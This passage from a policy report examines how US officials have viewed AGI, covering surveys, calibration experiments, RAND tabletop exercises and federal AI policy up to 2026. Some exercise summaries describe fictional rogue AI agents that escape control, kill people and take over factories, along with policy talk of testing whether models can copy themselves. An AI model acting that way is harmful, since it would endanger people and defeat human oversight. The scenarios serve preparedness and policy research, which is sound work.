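In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) accused policymakers of taking AGI more seriously than scientists did, citing a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio argued that politicians facing hard problems want a transformative answer, and that companies that depend on investment are glad to offer one.

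Salvaggio also argued that officials don't know what they believe in, citing an interview with Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI. During the interview, the definition of AGI shifted from doing almost anything a person can do at a computer to replacing people in cognitively demanding jobs, which Salvaggio thought could describe a calculator. A government that accepts such a vague goal may put off decisions it could make now. For instance, it might let energy use rise in the hope that AGI will later solve climate change.

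The researchers' answer doesn't quite support the article's title, because someone can doubt that bigger versions of current systems will lead to AGI and still expect it soon from the new methods researchers keep inventing. Salvaggio also had no survey of officials to compare with the survey of scientists. IST's results partly fill that gap and support the comparison, at least for officials who specialise in AI. The respondents also complained about relying on industry, which supports Salvaggio's explanation.

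Calling those officials gullible assumes that the scientists' forecasts are more accurate, but the scientists' forecasts have been moving towards the officials'. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved thirteen years earlier.

Salvaggio is more convincing about how belief in AGI spreads. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares being a sceptic at a conference on AGI's dangers to "attending a church service for someone else's faith". IST recruited through networks that probably include many people who attend such conferences. Officials in these networks may expect AGI sooner than most scientists do, while officials outside them have hardly considered it. If so, Salvaggio and the respondents who complain about complacent colleagues could both be right about different officials.

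An official who agrees with Salvaggio on AGI would still have good reason to take AI seriously. On average, LEAP's experts gave a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity did by 2040, even though their median date for AGI is 2050.

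## Experiments and exercises with officials

IST's survey recorded what officials say about AI. Other researchers have relied less on self-reports by testing whether officials open material about AI, how accurately they judge probabilities, and what they recommend in a fictional crisis.

### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff, two researchers at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They registered the design of their study, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), in advance, which makes it harder to pick a hypothesis after seeing the results.

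Each office received one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. All six invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

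Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control and stories raised it by 34%, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, about 128 would have done so after expert information and 134 after a story. Schiff and Schiff also found that the ethical version did as well as the economic one, regardless of party. Economic arguments had dominated federal AI strategy documents in the preceding years, but apparently not because legislators were less interested in ethical ones.

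An office counted as engaged if someone clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. A click shows that the email got somebody's attention, but not that the legislator read the fact sheet, understood it or thought AI important, and a staff member may have clicked instead. People who already knew the subject well also had less reason to click. Offices in states that hadn't yet legislated on AI engaged more, so some clicks probably came from people who knew little about it.

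Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more. This suggests that noticing AI depends partly on having someone with time to read about it, and a president is more likely to have that than a legislator whose chamber meets one month a year. The emails also concerned the AI of 2021, and an official who clicks on a story about a wrongful arrest might still ignore one about superintelligence.

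### How well security officials judge probabilities

Many claims about AI reach officials as probabilities, such as a 30% chance that a rival will have a certain capability within two years. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested how well 1,894 national security officials handle probabilities. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were attending military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. Many were officers at about the rank of colonel, and others were civilians from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. The colleges included the test in their core courses, so in most classes more than 90% of students took part, a far higher rate than in most surveys of officials.

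Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, giving 63,130 judgements in all. Most statements concerned facts that Friedman could check immediately, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and others were forecasts.

People are overconfident if they are more certain of their judgements than their accuracy justifies. Statements they give a 90% chance of being true should turn out to be true about 90% of the time. When Friedman's officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

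Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability someone gives and *o* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it's false. Lower scores are better. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it's false, while an answer of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than they would have by answering 50% to everything.

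The statements that officials thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. If they had said 60% each time they said 90%, their average score on those statements would have improved from about 0.35 to about 0.25. Members of the public who took one version of the test were about equally overconfident, so a career in national security didn't seem to help.

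The officials also tended to believe false statements, a bias towards false positives. Friedman tested this by asking some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, so if the total is higher, at least one answer is too high. Across 280 pairs of questions, the average total was 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of the pairs.

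A short lesson on overconfidence improved officials' scores. Before the test, a randomly chosen group spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. This group averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't read it (lower is better). Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. But the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who always answered 50% would have, and because each official took only one test, nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week.

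The bias favours whichever claim a question puts forward, so it does not necessarily lead officials to overrate AI. They may well give too high a probability when asked how likely China is to have AGI by 2030, but they may also do so when asked how likely AI progress is to stall by then. This gives influence to whoever writes the question, who could be a lab executive or an economist who thinks AI is a bubble. If IST had asked its respondents how likely AI was to remain under human control, rather than to escape it, their answers might have implied a lower risk.

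Friedman recommends considering several explanations at once. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. An agency that asks only whether a Chinese data centre is for training AGI could make the same mistake.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI. Officials were also too confident that things were false. Statements that they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, so a minister who gives AGI a 10% chance may be too dismissive. Friedman's test also measured quick intuitions, and considered analysis may go wrong in other ways. He cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were *under*confident. In another study he cites, US intelligence estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons started out quite overconfident and improved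 over the years. Analysts could learn from those estimates because they eventually found out which countries had built a bomb, but they have had much less chance to check their judgements about AGI.

### RAND's invented crises

The RAND Corporation runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", in which officials and experts advise a fictional president. Girven, who works on them, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that the total has since reached the hundreds. Typically, ten to sixteen people play cabinet-level members of the National Security Council. An expert briefs them on a crisis a year or so in the future, their fictional staff offer options, and they discuss what to recommend. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

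The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to Aschenbrenner's forecast. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of it. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted direct government support.

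Players spent much of their time considering whether to believe either claim. Many favoured helping American companies through investment, looser energy rules or access to sensitive and even classified data. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed normal government procedures. Predd and colleagues' main findings include a framework for working with AI companies but don't mention taking one over. However, the company in the story had asked for help, so players never had to decide how to handle one that refused to cooperate.

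*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions with 50 players, 17 of whom were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only one session consisted entirely of officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack turns vehicles, drones and robots against people and kills 26 in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

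This is about as strong a warning shot as a scenario could include, but players first asked who had done it. If it was China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They couldn't easily prepare for a conflict with China while seeking its help. A real incident could therefore convince everyone that AI is dangerous and still leave them unable to agree on a response.

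Once they knew the cause, players considered measures as drastic as electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they still expected to depend on private companies. They thought shutting down infected robots and vehicles would require cooperation from the firms that made and ran them, and that analysing the rogue AI might require a partnership with the labs, which employ most of the experts. Smith and colleagues report no proposal to take over a lab. This is only weak evidence that a government would not nationalize labs, since owning one would have done little to stop agents that had already escaped.

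*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) ran a biological scenario ten times with 119 people, including senior government officials. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed by AI, which causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. The capability they wanted most was better detection of outbreaks. In Cheng and Katzke's virus scenario, by contrast, the government bought the company responsible. Timing may explain the difference, because a government already fighting a pandemic has more urgent things to do than buy a company.

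### A company the state has already backed

RAND's European exercises give the best evidence on a government's reluctance to act against an AI company. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

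The officials spent time arguing over whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They also had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting the government had failed to oversee it, and damaging a company they considered a strategic asset.

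These sessions suggest that becoming more involved with a lab can make a government less willing to use the powers it has, although forecasts of soft nationalization usually assume that involvement increases government control. A finance minister who has just announced a large investment in the national AI champion has a personal reason to hope that the company's safety report is right. But the officials thought public money and contracts could give them leverage to demand more information from developers. That would work best if the government asked before it paid.

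In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download. The officials lost most of the leverage they'd had in the first round, and taking over FlowGPT's developer wouldn't have restored it.

### Intelligence Rising

A longer game, Intelligence Rising, lets players take control of labs. Two teams typically play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours. Each turn covers two years, and a team can take two policy actions per turn, so a government that uses both on an election has none left for AI.

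Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reviewed 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. Most of the groups came from universities, training courses, think tanks, companies and effective altruism conferences, so probably few players were officials. *Beyond human control* (2025), a TIME article, describes a session in Paris whose 12 players included former officials. Within an hour, the US team had blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator said made an invasion of Taiwan more likely.

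In the 43 games, governments often tried to take over companies or form partnerships with them, but usually only near the end. Chinese teams were more likely to nationalize a company, and American teams to form a partnership. In the American partnerships, the company often decided whether to deploy the most advanced AI, while the government protected it with military force. That arrangement would not by itself meet Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a government-led project. American teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act.

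The game's rules helped produce this result, so it supports those who expect soft nationalization in the United States less than it seems to. When an American team tried to nationalize a company, the person running the game could require the team to pass an extra check representing opposition in Congress or a challenge in court. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that governments in the game were slow and reactive. Some government players were still working on misinformation while companies were automating jobs on a large scale. But the designers had designed the game so that companies would get ahead of any government that didn't act early.

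Another result depends less on the games' rules. In almost every game, the person running it explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many players knew the arguments about AI safety well, and some worked in the field. Their behaviour suggests that officials might not slow down even if they understood the danger.

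### From the table to the cabinet room

State legislators are poor stand-ins for the people who would decide whether to take over a lab. They don't command armies or receive intelligence about China, and presidents don't learn about AI through unsolicited emails from think tanks. Friedman's colonels and diplomats are better stand-ins, since some of them will write the papers that ministers read. The former cabinet-level officials in RAND's exercises are better still, but there were few of them, and RAND invited people partly for their interest in AI.

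Games also lack real consequences, and it's hard to say which way that biases them. A player who recommends seizing a company won't face its lawyers, watch its best researchers resign or lose an election. That should make a takeover more tempting in a game than in life. RAND's players apparently didn't propose one, which is slight evidence against the forecasts of state control. But the players weren't afraid either, and a president who had just seen 26 people die in Los Angeles might be willing to do things that a volunteer in a two-hour exercise wouldn't consider.

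RAND designed its exercises to help governments prepare, and Girven says prediction is not their goal. The published findings describe what players discussed but don't count how many would have supported each option. Researchers could measure that support in an experiment. They could tell half the groups that China is a year from AGI and the other half that it is ten years away, give both the same list of options, including a state takeover, and compare their votes.

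## What officials said and did about AI before 2026

Real officials, unlike the players in RAND's exercises, have to find the money, use legal powers and answer for the results. The US federal government has been making public decisions about modern AI since 2016, long enough to compare what officials said with what they did.

### "Little impact on current policy"

The Obama White House considered AGI and decided not to worry about it yet. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. The report defined AGI much as researchers do and described the fear that machines might rapidly improve themselves beyond human control. The council concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It thought AI comparable to human intelligence was very unlikely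 within twenty years. It also argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified, namely deal with existing privacy, security and safety problems and fund research on the longer-term ones.

That last argument is weaker than the forecast. If officials had expected superintelligence, they might have wanted to protect the leading labs from foreign spies, which has little to do with the privacy of medical records.

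The council recommended that a subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on milestones towards general AI, and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one. Milestones suggested by researchers included a robot that could do all the housework, and a program that learned to translate English into Spanish and then quickly picked up Chinese and French. Language models passed something like the translation test years before any robot could clean a whole house, so an official using that list would have had conflicting evidence about how close general AI was. The council also warned that progress would be harder to monitor if competition made the labs secretive.

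President Obama took a similar view in a WIRED interview quoted in Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars*. He said his top science advisers had given him the impression that generalised AI was "a reasonably long way away".

Congress held its first hearing devoted to AI on 30 November 2016. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired it, recognized the economic and military stakes. In his opening statement, published in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, he cited a prediction that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035 and warned that losing the lead to China or Russia could harm national security. He also asked when Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, would go online. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft replied that nothing like it was close to possible with current technology, according to Route Fifty (2016).

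Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the senators that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). He thought it more important to answer the questions that could be answered now, which would help with later ones such as job losses. In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he asked the government to monitor the field and forecast its progress. All the witnesses wanted more public money for research. At a House hearing in June 2018, partly about general AI, Tim Persons, chief scientist of Congress's audit agency, told Brockman that many technologists were mildly sceptical about how soon it would appear, according to IPWatchdog.

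In these years, then, officials who doubted that AGI was close were mostly repeating what researchers had told them.

Congress had also set up a commission on AI and national security, led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In March 2021, they wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They asked for $40 billion for research as a "modest down payment", perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, a new White House technology council and an academy to train digital specialists for government. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025.

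Congress gave the chip industry more than the commission had suggested, but it created neither the council nor the academy, although Schmidt and Work had called the lack of skilled people the government's most conspicuous AI deficit. A chip shortage had just cost one American car company an estimated $2.5 billion, so even legislators who had never thought about AI had a reason to vote for chip factories. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

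### Chips for China

The strongest early evidence that officials took AI seriously is the US decision in 2022 to restrict chip exports to China. Washington had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that approach in September 2022, when he said that in technologies such as advanced chips the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them. Officials quoted Sullivan's phrase to explain the rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

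The restrictions covered more than finished chips. Washington would normally refuse licences for American equipment bound for Chinese-owned factories that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, and Americans needed a licence to help such factories. The stated reasons were mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) mentions weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems and faster, more accurate military decisions, as well as surveillance of Chinese citizens.

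Officials imposed these rules at the expense of American chip companies and almost two months before the release of ChatGPT, so they hadn't waited for a public shock. But they could have wanted to keep good chips away from a rival's nuclear weapons designers without believing in AGI. Some officials were at least considering the possibility of AGI. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes a planning exercise that Sullivan organised in the White House Situation Room in 2022. It covered the possible outcomes of an AI arms race with China, from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI.

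Sullivan also said that the $52 billion in the new CHIPS Act exceeded the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. But the money was for making and researching chips, and it gave the government no say over which AI models American labs trained.

### From promises to a memorandum

ChatGPT led the president himself to take up AI. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had made legally non-binding promises to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect the weights of unreleased ones.

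Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible*, in which the villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David and found plenty more to worry about. The episode resembles Reagan's experience with *WarGames*, but this film can't have started Biden's AI policy, because it opened on 12 July, two months after the heads of the leading labs had visited the White House. Reed said Biden had also seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. His account fits Yarhi-Milo's finding about vivid impressions, though here they probably strengthened a decision that was already under way.

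Biden issued his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. It used the Defense Production Act only to collect information, though that law might one day let a president take over much of the industry. Its reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No known model had then reached that threshold, so officials were writing rules for more powerful systems than those they had seen. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, companies had to notify the government when they planned to train such a model and report the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether it could copy itself.

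By October 2024 the White House had a fairly good grasp of how uncertain AI's future was. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, told an audience of officers and officials that he had been asking scientists and lab executives for four years what to expect next. Some thought AI would keep growing exponentially and transform the world within the decade. Others thought progress had reached a plateau or soon would, and that applying existing systems would matter most. Sullivan said his job was to prepare the government for either outcome and everything in between.

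In the accompanying order to agencies, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) recognised that the latest advances had happened mostly outside government and that the forces behind them showed "little sign of abating". He told departments to bring in foreign AI talent, find weak points in the chip supply chain and improve intelligence on threats to American labs. The Commerce Department would lead safety tests of frontier models before release, and the Energy Department would handle nuclear risks. Companies would take part voluntarily.

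Biden signed the memorandum twelve days before the presidential election, leaving much of this work to the next president. Many of the tasks were studies due within 180 days, by 22 April 2025, three months into the new term. The memorandum also had a classified annex, so the public text may understate what the government was doing. But Sullivan admitted that there wasn't enough money. Federal funding for research outside defence had fallen significantly that year, and Congress still hadn't funded the science programmes it had authorised alongside the chip factories.

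### The Manhattan Project that Congress didn't build

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before China did. MeriTalk reports that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. Aschenbrenner had predicted such a program. According to The Washington Times (2024), the commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people.

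The proposed project was less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggested. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for the project in defence purchasing. The companies could have trained the models and kept them, and the project would then not have counted as government-led under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test.

In January 2025, *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) recommended "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project. It was published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Schmidt had founded after his commission closed. Two months later, however, Schmidt and two co-authors argued publicly against a Manhattan Project for AGI, partly because China might sabotage it.

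By the end of 2025 Congress had not created the programme. The closest thing was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data to train AI for research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. It provided no new money and left the race to build AGI to the companies. Congress did less, requiring the Pentagon in that December's defence act to form a steering committee on very advanced AI, including AGI.

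### The turn of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the order the only binding federal regulation that specifically targeted frontier AI development. The next day Trump showed his interest in AI by standing beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on American data centres.

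In late January 2025, officials got a warning of sorts about foreign competition in AI, though not about its dangers. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost much less to train. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry and added that cheaper AI could be a good thing.

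DeepSeek drew wide attention, but people disagreed about what it meant for the chip controls. Supporters of the controls wanted to tighten them, while critics thought DeepSeek had shown that they didn't work. The administration first tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling China a chip called the H20, and in the summer it let the sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

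These sales are important evidence of what the administration believed, because they reduced the American lead that Sullivan had wanted to maximise. An administration that expected computing power to decide a race to AGI within a few years would probably not have sold it to its main rival. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that China would become dependent on American technology if it could buy it and would build its own if it couldn't. That argument makes sense if the contest will last for decades and market share matters, but much less if AGI is three years away.

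At a summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In May he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, an alarming forecast. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He expected AI to destroy fewer jobs than many people feared, and pointed out that cash machines hadn't eliminated bank tellers. He therefore took the forecast's argument about China seriously but apparently doubted its economics.

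Members of Congress were also discussing AGI more openly. In May 2025, executives including OpenAI's Sam Altman asked senators for a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). Two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, said that losing the race to China would be "catastrophic" (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*), a stronger version of what he had said in 2016. In June, at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the chairman called AI leadership a "defining question for this century", and Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether an AI that had escaped every government's control might threaten them all. In September, policymakers attended a forum in the Capitol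 on warning signs of AGI and loss of control (Federation of American Scientists, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk*). The Future of Life Institute was a partner in the event, so the agenda is not a neutral guide to the concerns of members of Congress.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, contained more than ninety recommendations. Most were meant to help companies build faster, with quicker permits for data centres, fewer rules and more exports. But it also recommended that the Commerce Department's testing centre, which Biden had founded as the AI Safety Institute, examine frontier models for national security risks, and that the Pentagon arrange priority access to private computing power in a national emergency. Such access would have given the state a claim on the labs' most important resource during an emergency, but no say over their ordinary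 work. The same month the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as it had already done with OpenAI.

In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a larger advance. Sacks wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no model was improving itself and the leading companies' models were performing about equally well. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

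One disappointing release couldn't prove that. But Sacks's observation about the companies was accurate at the time, and it weakened the case for state control, because taking over one firm gains the government very little if four others have similar models. Sacks's doubt that AGI was close removed the main reason for emergency measures, though he still thought AI was extremely important and wanted America to dominate it.

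### Slow, or deliberately restrained?

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, has given the fullest defence of the earlier restraint. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* published in March 2025, Buchanan said the White House had been preparing for something that would arrive after it left office. Klein, frustrated, asked why nearly everything was voluntary if the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away. Buchanan answered that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts, which he called "intellectual humility". He saw no contradiction in expecting AGI soon and having no detailed plan for 2027. He made an exception for chip controls because they would help in almost any future and give the government more time.

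Readers who discussed the interview online were divided. One said the government "hasn't a clue", since even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify drastic action. Another thought the government was too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated. Sceptics such as Marcus objected to the premise. *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI* agreed that AGI would matter enormously but argued that Klein was far too sure it was close.

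Buchanan's account explains the chip controls well. Biden's officials imposed these expensive controls thinking they knew what they would achieve, but asked very little of the labs, where they were unsure what further demands would do. Officials who simply hadn't understood AI probably wouldn't have acted this way.

It doesn't explain the lack of people and money. Expert testers would also be useful in almost any future, yet the AI Safety Institute received about $10 million in 2024, roughly a five-thousandth of the money for chips. Congress deserves much of the blame for that. The White House did recruit more than 200 AI specialists across the government, but that was few for a government that hoped to check the work of several frontier labs. Relying on orders and promises also made the rules easier to undo. Trump could cancel Biden's reporting rules with a signature, but he would have needed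 Congress's help if they had been passed as a law.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, rejects both explanations in *The AGI Mythology*. It describes the government under both presidents as the "chief enabler" of American AI companies, using investment, executive power and deliberate inaction to push them ahead. In its view, officials were neither slow nor humble, and talk of AGI gave them an excuse to ignore the harm AI was already doing. This account fits 2025 better than the Biden years, when the companies at least had to report on their largest models.

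On The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan summarised the Biden approach to China as "compete like hell" while keeping the rivalry from becoming a conflict. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him, came away thinking there was a gap in preparation for the most extreme possibilities. The people warning about those possibilities may be partly responsible for that gap. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* observes that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asks what that would mean. After the recording, Labenz asked Sullivan how the podcast could be more useful to someone in his position, and Sullivan told him to be as concrete as possible.

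## How the United States government took a hand in frontier AI in 2026

The restraint that Buchanan defended, and that Trump's officials took further in 2025, did not last through 2026. In February the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic change the terms on which it supplied AI to the armed forces. In June a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and officials asked OpenAI to hold back a release. By December six companies had promised to hire safety auditors. Officials relied on contracts, existing export rules and requests that companies were reluctant to refuse, without waiting for Congress to pass a law on frontier models.

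### The Pentagon and its supplier

Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified work but barred the government from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop the restrictions.

Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Pentagon instead declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Officials normally reserve that label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to sabotage American systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work within a day of the government's move against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto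 Licensing System*, a critique by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The government then defended the designation in federal court.

The two threats contradicted each other. Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude would have implied that the military needed the model, but blacklisting the company implied that the model was unsafe for the military to use. The Pentagon was probably using both threats to bargain. It clearly valued the models, but it wanted control over the terms on which Anthropic supplied them, not over the lab or its research.

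In June Trump made a similar position general policy in a national security memorandum. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), departments must ensure that nobody, including the supplier, can without prior approval disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The memorandum replaced Biden's of October 2024, which the White House blamed for leaving the military dependent on single vendors. By the time Trump signed it, eight companies had agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon can manage without any one of them, so none is likely to have as much bargaining power as Anthropic had in February.

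### A model that could hack, and the June order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and reported that a preview version had on its own found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). By late May, the White House had an executive order ready and had invited the heads of AI companies to watch Trump sign it. He abruptly postponed the signing, then approved a nearly identical order on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

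The most important change concerned time. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer released it to other partners, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The procedure in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, has four steps:

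1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

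Developers take part voluntarily, and that section expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at finding software flaws wouldn't qualify.

Commentators immediately disagreed about what the order would lead to. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) concluded that it ruled out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but observed that a government test for dangerous abilities was exactly what such an agency would need. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) welcomed the voluntary design but warned that officials could still turn the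 review into a barrier that favoured established companies.

### How an export rule stopped an American product

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get an export licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version of Mythos it had just released to the public. This applied even to foreign persons who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

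American export law covers some transfers of technology inside the country, called "deemed exports". If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in Ohio, the law can treat this as shipping the technology to the engineer's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

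An AI company generally doesn't know its users' nationalities. If a Cleveland hospital has 4,000 staff using Fable through one account, Anthropic doesn't know which of them are foreigners on work visas. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce had therefore removed both models from the American market without ordering Anthropic to stop serving Americans.

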